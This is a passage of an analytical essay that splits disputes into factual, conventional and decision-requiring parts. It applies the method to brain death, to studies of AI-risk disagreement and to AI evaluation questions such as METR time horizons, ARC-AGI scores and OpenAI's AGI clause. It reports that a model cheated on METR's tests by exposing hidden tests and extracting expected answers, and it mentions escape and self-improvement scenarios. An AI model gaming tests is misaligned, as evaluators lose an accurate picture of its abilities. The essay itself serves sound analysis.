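The Harvard committee gave two reasons for needing a new definition. Irreversibly comatose patients were a heavy burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. These are reasons for treating such patients as dead, not evidence that they have died. In *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (Harvard Gazette, 2018), Truog similarly distinguishes between the committee's confidence that it could identify patients who would never wake and its proposal to call this state death.

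The committee also had a factual argument. A stopped heart had been a good enough sign of death when the brain always died a few minutes later, but ventilators could now keep the heart beating after the brain had died. This shows that the two signs no longer always occurred together, but it doesn't determine which one doctors should follow.

Nevertheless, the committee said that deciding whether a patient met its criteria was "solely a medical issue". It also thought no new statute should be necessary, because American courts treated death as a question of fact. Two people could agree about the state of every cell in a patient's brain and still disagree about whether surgeons may remove her heart, so this is the sort of choice the fifth step should catch.

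It helps to ask separately when doctors may turn off a ventilator, when they may remove organs and when the heirs may inherit. A single definition of death answers all three, but the best answers might differ. Clinton notes that in 1968 doctors had no consistently accepted way to withdraw a ventilator from a comatose patient who was still alive. Declaring the patient dead solved that problem. In 1976 a court ruled in the Karen Ann Quinlan case that somebody could refuse such treatment on a patient's behalf. This weakened the committee's first reason for redefining death, since a family could now stop treatment without a new definition. The ruling did not help with transplants, because under the *dead donor rule* surgeons must not kill a patient by taking organs.

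Many philosophers would deny that the definition of death is purely a choice. Robert Veatch argued that people die when they permanently lose consciousness, even if they still breathe. The 1980 statute rejects that view. Bernat argues that death is the end of the organism as a whole, which exists only while its parts work together in a certain way. If one of these accounts is true, legislators could adopt a false one. Further observation of patients seems unlikely to settle the argument, which suggests that it needs a decision. But the philosophers don't think they are free to choose the answer, so the two tests give different results.

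The philosopher Richard Roelofs suggested splitting the question again. One part is whether brain death is a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle. The other is whether people should treat it like any other death. Legislators have to decide the second even if philosophers never agree about the first. The first still matters to the second, because somebody convinced that brain-dead patients are alive has a powerful reason not to remove their hearts.

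### Beliefs that seem to conflict

A person can also find the question troubling without having anyone to argue with. She may believe all of the following:

1. A patient whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning is dead.
2. A patient with a warm body and a beating heart is alive.
3. Some patients fit both descriptions.
4. Nobody is both dead and alive.

These claims are inconsistent. McMath's parents would have kept the second and given up the first. Bernat does the opposite, arguing that machines can keep many parts of a body alive after the organism has died. His opponents mostly accept his idea of an organism but think the organism survives brain death. Their case has some force, because a few brain-dead women on ventilators have stayed pregnant long enough for doctors to deliver a living child.

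Somebody could instead deny the fourth claim by distinguishing two senses of "dead". *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* defends a view of this sort, in which patients who have irreversibly lost consciousness and their moral status are dead in the sense that matters socially, though their remains may still be biologically alive.

This removes the contradiction and explains why both of the first two claims are attractive. But it would not have ended the dispute in Oakland. The hospital and McMath's mother would still have had to ask which sense of "dead" should determine when to turn off a ventilator, so they would have been back at the choice about what the definition is for. So the question is paradoxical mainly for people who think death must be a single thing. Bernat finds that the neurologists he lectures to generally accept brain death, while philosophers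 criticise it heavily.

### From a decision to a rule and back

In 1957 an Arkansas couple were in a car crash that killed the husband immediately. His wife stayed in a coma and died 17 days later. Somebody argued in court that both had died in the crash. As the Harvard committee recounts, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the argument in 1958, remarking that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". The court treated this definition as a settled biological fact and refused to consider medical evidence against it. The definition is better described as a convention that doctors and courts had long followed, and that raised few difficulties before ventilators.

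By 1968 people were no longer comfortable with the answers the convention gave, and they had to choose whether to keep it. In May of that year surgeons in Virginia took the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain injury, without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death, but the surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that Tucker was already dead. Clinton describes this as the first time loss of brain function counted as legal death in the United States. In 1970 Kansas had passed the first statute recognising brain death. Other states followed with different wordings, until the model statute of 1980 gave them a common one. After Maine's legislature enacted it as the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1983), a doctor in Maine could look up the standard.

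The evidence about the hypothalamus later reopened the question. The statute requires the loss of every brain function, but doctors were declaring people dead who still had some. The American Academy of Neurology considers this remaining function inconsequential, but some courts questioned brain death because medical practice did not match the statute.

Responding to the discovery required a separate decision. States could change the law to match the tests, or doctors could change the tests to match the law, for instance by requiring a scan that shows no blood flow in the brain. Bernat expected a scan requirement to significantly reduce the number of organ donors. The committees revising the statute decided that the law should generally follow accepted medical practice.

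New technology also exposed an ambiguity in the word "irreversible". Suppose a donor's heart has been still for five minutes and nobody intends to restart it, although doctors might be able to. The loss of circulation is *permanent*, because it will not be reversed, but it is not yet *irreversible* in the strict sense, because somebody could reverse it. Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission behind the 1980 statute, told Bernat that they had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". A rule can therefore stop settling a question it had settled for years, even if its wording stays the same.

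The commissioners, by then called the Uniform Law Commission, began trying to revise the statute in 2020. Their discussion draft, *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), set out two options. One kept the old standard. The other replaced total loss of brain function with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of the brain stem's reflexes. An optional section let people object in advance to a declaration of brain death. The National Catholic Bioethics Center, in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), called the new definition a travesty, arguing that a person in a coma is by definition alive.

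The commission paused the work later that year. In *By Statute or by Common Law?*, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), three leaders of the drafting committee, explained that a widely acceptable definition would need more time and discussion. The commission lists the project as not currently active in *Drafting Committees*.

Clinton thinks the 1980 drafters made this trouble more likely by avoiding the philosophical argument, and that a successful revision will have to take a clearer position. She may be right about the unusual cases. But she also thinks states adopted the original so quickly because it avoided taking a position, and a clearer one might win less support. Thumma and colleagues put declarations of brain death at less than 0.5 per cent of American deaths, so a rule could work well for almost all deaths and still fail in the cases that reach court.

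The 1980 wording remains the law in most states, so the legal question is still conventional. What the law ought to be remains open, and new techniques continue to raise that question. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, reports that, despite new guidelines meant to protect donors, bioethicists have concerns about a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them.

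### Why a label needs a date

A useful label names one part of a dispute, along with the time and, where a law is involved, the place. "Conventional" is too broad a label for the whole dispute over brain death. What California law required in December 2013 was a conventional question. What Kansas legislators should enact in 1970 required a decision. Whether any blood was reaching McMath's brain was an empirical question, regardless of state law.

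The label given to a question is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong. The Arkansas court mistook a convention for a biological fact and so refused evidence that might have shown the difference. People can guard against such mistakes by writing down what would make them change a label, such as a new law, a new kind of measurement or a case that the existing rule does not cover.

The parts can also depend on one another. In McMath's case the legal standard was easy to look up, but she met it only if she had irreversibly lost all brain function. If Shewmon was right about the blood flow, McMath was alive under the California law that the judge used to declare her dead.

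## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

The dispute over Jahi McMath had two main parties and concerned one patient. The dispute over AI risk involves far more people, most of whom have never spoken to one another, and they worry about different things. Some fear that an AI system more capable than any human will escape control and kill everyone. Others are more concerned about lost jobs, or about people preferring chatbots to friends.

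It is often hard to tell whether people who argue about AI risk disagree about facts, words or values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out in *Why They Disagree* by using language models to compare what guests had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where interviews typically last two or three hours.

### How the models sorted the arguments

The interviews date from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI and picked out the guest's conclusions and premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and produced the final version. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically with four to seven premises each.

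The models sorted the premises into five types. In an argument about lorry drivers, for example, "Some lorries already drive themselves" would be factual, "Most lorries will drive themselves by 2040" would be a forecast, and "Self-driving lorries put drivers out of work" would be causal. These three types are all empirical. "Someone who only watches a screen is not a driver" would be definitional, and "It is bad for a town to lose its jobs" would be evaluative.

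About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated. The models filled in these premises on the assumption that the guest meant the argument to make sense. Guests left less than 10 per cent of their facts and forecasts unstated, compared with about 40 per cent of their definitions and value judgements.

The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for premises that contradicted each other. They labeled a disagreement a *root* if it did not depend on any of the pair's other disagreements, and *derivative* if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root.

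### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks and that engineers can manage them by improving systems gradually. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people. He compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine.

LeCun expects engineers to build systems as smart as a cat first, and to add safeguards as the systems get smarter. Turbojets became safe this way over decades, without anyone first discovering a general principle of safety. He thinks people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. No method of checking software gives complete certainty, especially if the software can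 rewrite itself, and humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

The models found seven disagreements between the two men, of which three were roots:

- a forecast, about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up;
- a causal claim, about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable;
- a factual claim, about whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

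They judged that the other four, such as whether improving an AI system also makes it safer, all followed from the first.

The two arguments contain 23 premises, of which 12 are factual, 7 causal, 3 forecasts and 1 definitional. If people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, about half of the roots should have been factual, but only one of the three roots was. Koçak and colleagues made the same comparison for every pair and averaged the results.

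Some of the labels for this pair look doubtful. The two forecasts in the first root are compatible, because AI could advance gradually and still end up rewriting itself. Even if Yampolskiy agreed with LeCun about the pace, he would presumably still doubt that anyone could verify such a system, so at least one of the disagreements labelled derivative would remain. The other two roots both depend on whether there would be a second chance, so they may be the same question.

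The two conclusions may also be compatible. Nobody can guarantee that no turbojet will ever fail, but airlines manage the risk, and LeCun could say the same about AI. Yampolskiy might answer that even a small risk adds up. If the chance of losing control were 1 per cent a year, the chance of losing it at least once in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. They would then have to discuss how small the yearly risk must be before people should accept it. That question is decision-requiring, and neither argument covers it, as the models recorded them.

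### Extinction, jobs and relationships

Koçak and colleagues studied three debates in detail: whether AI might cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships. The table gives each type's share of the premises (the base rate) and its share of the root disagreements.

| Type | Extinction: premises | Extinction: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots | Relationships: premises | Relationships: roots |
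|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

In the debate about extinction, causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Facts were the most common type of premise, but they caused only half as many disagreements as their share of premises would suggest. Together, these three empirical types made up about 85 per cent of the roots, compared with 93 per cent in the debate about jobs and 60 per cent in the debate about relationships.

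Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs were about forecasts. Many optimists expected AI to create new jobs, as earlier machines had done, while some pessimists thought this pattern would break once machines could do mental work too. But disagreements about jobs can also involve values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the job losses would correct themselves, which are causal questions. They also disagreed about whether a change that benefits people on average, but harms many of them, calls for urgent action. Better employment figures might settle the first two disagreements but not the third.

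The debate about relationships seems to depend more on values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, said that 80 per cent of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute any such figure, but he preferred real human contact and was concerned about AI personas on dating apps. Every disagreement the models found between them was evaluative.

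One pair proves little about the whole debate, and the overall result is uncertain. Of all the disagreements about relationships, both root and derivative, 33.4 per cent were evaluative, which is 7.8 percentage points above the base rate. That difference is not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −4.8 to +20.6), and neither is the 3.7-point excess of definitional disagreements. There were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions about relationships, so a few unusual guests could have produced either excess.

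Many apparent opponents did not contradict each other. For example, someone can believe both that chatbots comfort lonely people and that chatbots may manipulate children. The models classified 82 per cent of the opposed pairs on extinction as real conflicts, but only 37 per cent of those on jobs and 26 per cent of those on relationships. Optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of premises when they discussed the same topic, which counts against the idea that one side argues from evidence and the other from values.

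People on the same side often had different reasons. Ten of the optimists about extinction risk saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Four others argued that a truly intelligent system could reason about ethics and would not single-mindedly pursue a catastrophic goal. A sudden breakthrough might alarm the first group but not the second, so the optimists don't share a single crux.

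### How far to trust the labels

The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of people who worry about AI. Many are technologists or scientists, and a long interview with a technically minded host may encourage them to explain mechanisms instead of defending their values. Politicians or trade unionists might argue differently. Koçak and colleagues also make no claim about the guests' private reasons. A guest who dislikes a technology for moral reasons may still talk about its dangers because that seems more likely to persuade the audience.

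The interviews also span eight years, so the models compared guests who may have been talking about very different technology. Two guests who would have agreed if interviewed in the same year could appear to disagree about how capable AI is now.

Two doctoral students checked part of the models' work by comparing 200 arguments with the summaries they came from. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But the models had also written those summaries, and the students did not compare the arguments with the interviews. They also did not check the later steps, in which the models identified which premises conflicted, what type each conflict was and whether it was a root.

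For those later steps, the main evidence of reliability is how often the models agreed. In the debate about extinction, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74 per cent of the time. When they did, they gave it the same type 85 per cent of the time. In 73 per cent of cases, both matched the final verdict on whether a disagreement was a root. These rates are fairly good, but two models can make the same mistake.

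The finding that values cause few disagreements about extinction depends on the last of these steps. Evaluative disagreements were rarer than expected among the roots, but about as common as expected among all disagreements (16.1 per cent, against a base rate of 16.6 per cent). The models therefore classified many disagreements about values as following from other disagreements. The excess of causal disagreements and forecasts is more reliable, because it appears whether or not derivative disagreements are included.

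The models found few factual disagreements, but there may be others they didn't count. They counted a disagreement only when two premises made incompatible claims about the same thing. If LeCun mentions turbojets and Yampolskiy mentions perpetual motion, neither has said whether he accepts the other's facts. Speakers also have good reason to choose facts that nobody will dispute.

Except for the empirical ones, the five types don't match the four kinds of question very well. "Definitional" covers both words whose meaning people can look up and words whose meaning they still have to choose. "Evaluative" covers both moral beliefs and open decisions, such as how much risk to accept. The models labelled judgements about actions separately from judgements about outcomes, which might have helped, but the paper combines the two. The method also can't detect a paradox, because it only compares one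 person's premises with another's.

The scheme also has no place for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen thought arguments that AI will destroy humanity made no testable predictions, so he dismissed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky described how a system might find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. The models classified the first root of the two men's disagreement as factual. But Andreessen might accept that Yudkowsky's story is possible and still deny that it counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate this kind of disagreement from the others.

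They also consider the objection that speakers leave their values unsaid, so an analysis of what they said could miss a moral conflict. They reply first that the models recover unstated premises. This helps, but the models miss some. The recorded arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy contain no value judgements, not even that human extinction would be bad, which both men obviously assume. The second reply is that an earlier experiment brought opponents together for weeks and led to the same conclusion.

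### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that experiment in April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk. Nine of these were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were experts concerned about the risk, recruited through the organisation that funded the project and through the effective altruism community.

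All of them estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

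| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The small change may not have come from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

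The participants also looked for cruxes that somebody could check by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found such a system, and the concerned participants would become less worried if none did. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

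A question that seems important may still do little to change people's minds, because the answer they expect would move them only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer to some question will turn out to be "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, but a "no", which she considers four times as likely, would raise it only to 29.7 per cent.

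The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes mostly involved research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes involved lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Progress in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned group without affecting the sceptics. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either group.

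The groups were closer on longer-term questions. The median participant in each group thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 per cent chance. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the median concerned participant saying 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

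Some of the disagreement was about general assumptions rather than forecasts about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents, and thought a more intelligent species might be similarly dangerous to us. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. These differences resemble the disagreement between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, and would help explain why two months of argument had so little effect.

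The experiment only partly supports Koçak and colleagues, because everyone in it was trying to explain a difference between two probabilities. A person's values could influence their estimate, for example through wishful thinking, but two people who gave the same probability and disagreed about how much risk to accept would not have counted as disagreeing.

Some people may have disagreed about the probability while agreeing about what to do. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance that most of humanity would die was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. If their threshold for acting is below 1 per cent, they would act whichever figure was right.

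Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had changed, and 24 per cent said that nobody's had. The other 41 per cent said the answer was complicated, often because they had learned when each theory holds but had not given up their own.

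### What later forecasts add

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts would still be very unsure what to expect even if they all adopted the same view.

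Repeated surveys can also show whether people change their minds. The first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked how AI would affect human society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey that repeated this question. It also asked when *artificial general intelligence*, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might arrive, and what would enable or block it. People who expect different obstacles can watch whether those obstacles appear, which may show who is right before the technology arrives.

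Another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asks about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, as well as smaller disasters and losses from cybercrime. Researchers can check the forecasts of smaller events much sooner. But as the 2023 cruxes suggest, a forecaster who is right about cybercrime may not persuade anyone about extinction.

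People can also agree on a measurement and disagree about what it implies. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about what might happen if AI speeds up AI research. It notes some progress in measuring how well AI systems do AI research, but significant disagreement about what the results imply. This fits the finding that guests on the podcast disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about present facts.

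*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to conflict with the podcast results. It separated experts' disagreement about how fast AI will progress from their disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and found that the second was the main source of disagreement. This looks more like a causal dispute, whereas Koçak and colleagues found that forecasts were the largest source of disagreement about jobs.

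The results may differ mostly because the studies label disagreements differently. Altman's claim that AI will create new jobs is a forecast in Koçak and colleagues' scheme, but it is also a claim about AI's effect on the economy. Two economists could both expect highly capable AI by 2035 and disagree about how many jobs it would create. Karger and colleagues would classify this as a disagreement about AI's effects, and Koçak and colleagues could classify it as a disagreement between forecasts. The results would conflict more seriously if the podcast guests had mainly disagreed about how soon highly capable AI would arrive, but the published totals do not separate forecasts about AI's abilities from forecasts about its effects.

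Karger and colleagues also asked which policies people wanted. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The general public supported those and broader ones, including a guaranteed job and a universal basic income. Part of this difference may come from different forecasts, since someone who expects mass unemployment has more reason to want a guaranteed income. But people with the same forecast could still disagree about what society owes workers who lose their jobs, as Altman and Dalio did.

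## Four AI safety questions taken apart

Companies, governments and engineers face four specific questions about AI: how long a task a model can do, whether it is AGI, whether it is safe enough to release, and whether an agent could be useful and still let people shut it down. We can split each one into parts with the procedure that worked on brain death, and people usually argue about only one or two of those parts.

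### How long a task can this model do?

METR measures AI systems partly by the length of the tasks they can finish. It gives a model a set of software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

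In its June evaluation, METR (2026) got three very different horizons from the same runs because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

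| How METR treats a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts tasks of four lengths, ten times each, and cheats more often on the longer ones. The last three columns show its success rate under each rule.

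| Human time | Solved | Failed | Cheated | Cheating fails | Cheating left out | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops to 50 per cent on tasks of about 10 hours. If the tester leaves those runs out, it drops to 50 per cent on tasks of about 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model still succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the longest tasks, so its horizon lies beyond them and the tester can only extrapolate. Leaving runs out also means the 33 per cent figure depends on just three runs. When METR left runs out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five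 years of full-time work.

What the model did in each run is an empirical question, though METR may not detect every case of cheating. METR's scoring rule is a *measurement rule*, a stated procedure that turns observations into a number or a verdict. METR had already adopted this rule, so what counts as the model's horizon under the standard method is a conventional question. Applying the rule to the runs gives 11.3 hours.

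Whether METR should use that rule is a separate question. Converting a result from one of the three rules to another requires going back to the runs, unlike converting metres to feet. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking also depends on the rule. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. If a government required extra security for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt only under the standard rule.

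This choice partly makes up for missing evidence. When a model cheats, nobody learns whether it could have done the task honestly, so scoring the run as a success or a failure amounts to assuming an answer. METR could find out more by closing the loopholes and repeating those tasks.

Even then, people would want the number for different purposes. A company that needs software written gets nothing from a stolen answer. Someone worried about AI systems escaping their restrictions may see a clever exploit as a dangerous skill, though it is poor evidence that the model can do nearly seven weeks of honest work. So choosing the rule requires a decision that has consequences.

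METR avoided the choice by calling none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI, which supplied those scores, had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The wider public argument is more about whether METR's tasks resemble real work than about cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone familiar with the project might be faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He puts the length of real task that the models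 complete 80 per cent of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of that gap may depend on whose working time counts. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert can do a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses as its yardstick. If the full tenfold difference applied here, the gap would shrink to three- or fourfold. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. But a gap of that size would still be a fact about the models that no choice of yardstick would remove.

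METR has since changed its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful. A program can check whether code passes a test, but the measurement rule for this task includes the researchers' opinion, so someone has to decide whose opinion to use.

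### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A single model can also get different scores without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games where the player must work out the rules and the goal. The model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for OpenAI's model of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

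With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the Standard harness at any setting.

ARC Prize's two figures can both be correct because they came from different runs, whereas METR's were competing interpretations of one set of runs. According to ARC Prize, its figures are answers to two different questions. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays with the features its own developer built for it.

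OpenAI had argued for the second approach before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company complained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI said people should test models with the settings they would use in practice. That is a sensible way to choose a product, but a poor way to compare different companies' models if each gets different help.

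ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but a journalist with room for one number has to choose. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same harness. Mixing the two harnesses was a mistake, whichever one people prefer.

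ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. These claims are compatible because the score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline, as well as on whether the player finishes.

### Is this system AGI?

Two people can agree on which tests a system has passed and failed and still argue about whether it is AGI. Their dispute seems to be about a word, like the one over whether Pluto is a planet, yet for several years Microsoft could have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depending on the answer, because the companies' agreements treated AGI as a special case.

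Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the companies' public wording and press reports about the contracts.

| Date | The place of AGI in the agreements | What it would take to apply the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI plans to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft | A decision about which systems a broad definition covers |
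| 2023, as the press reported in 2024 | AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Mostly evidence about profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI, and an independent panel of experts verifies it | The panel's decision |
| April 2026 | Payments to Microsoft no longer depend on progress in technology | Nothing |

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That may have been clear enough for a mission, but it leaves open which jobs to count and who should compare the systems with humans. If OpenAI had claimed in 2019 that it had built AGI, people could have agreed on every test result and still not known whether the claim was true.

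The profit test is much easier to apply, although someone would still have to judge what a system is *able* to earn. But it measures profit rather than general intelligence. A narrow system might pass if it made enough money from advertising, and a brilliant one might fail because OpenAI gave it away. That would not matter if the companies only wanted a clear point at which to end Microsoft's rights, but nobody outside the contract would have had a reason to call the profitable system AGI.

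Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until AGI, and the expert panel would have checked any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had been reached. The panel's ruling would have turned a question that needed a decision into a conventional one, as the astronomers' vote on planets did. The panel would still have needed a definition of AGI, and OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contract's definition had not changed.

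Microsoft's announcement of the April 2026 terms does not mention AGI (Microsoft, 2026). It says that Microsoft will keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and The Decoder also reports that it has been removed.

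In effect, the companies used Chalmers's method of elimination, replacing "AGI" with dates and a cap. They could do this because they needed to decide who would get the technology and the money, which they could settle directly.

The argument continued after the clause ended. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. His claim is partly a forecast about how people will use the word "AGI", which a historian could check in ten years. ARC Prize, relying on much the same results, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

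Which evidence is relevant depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC Prize's games, using the more generous harness. That is impressive evidence of efficient learning, but the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most human skills. When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

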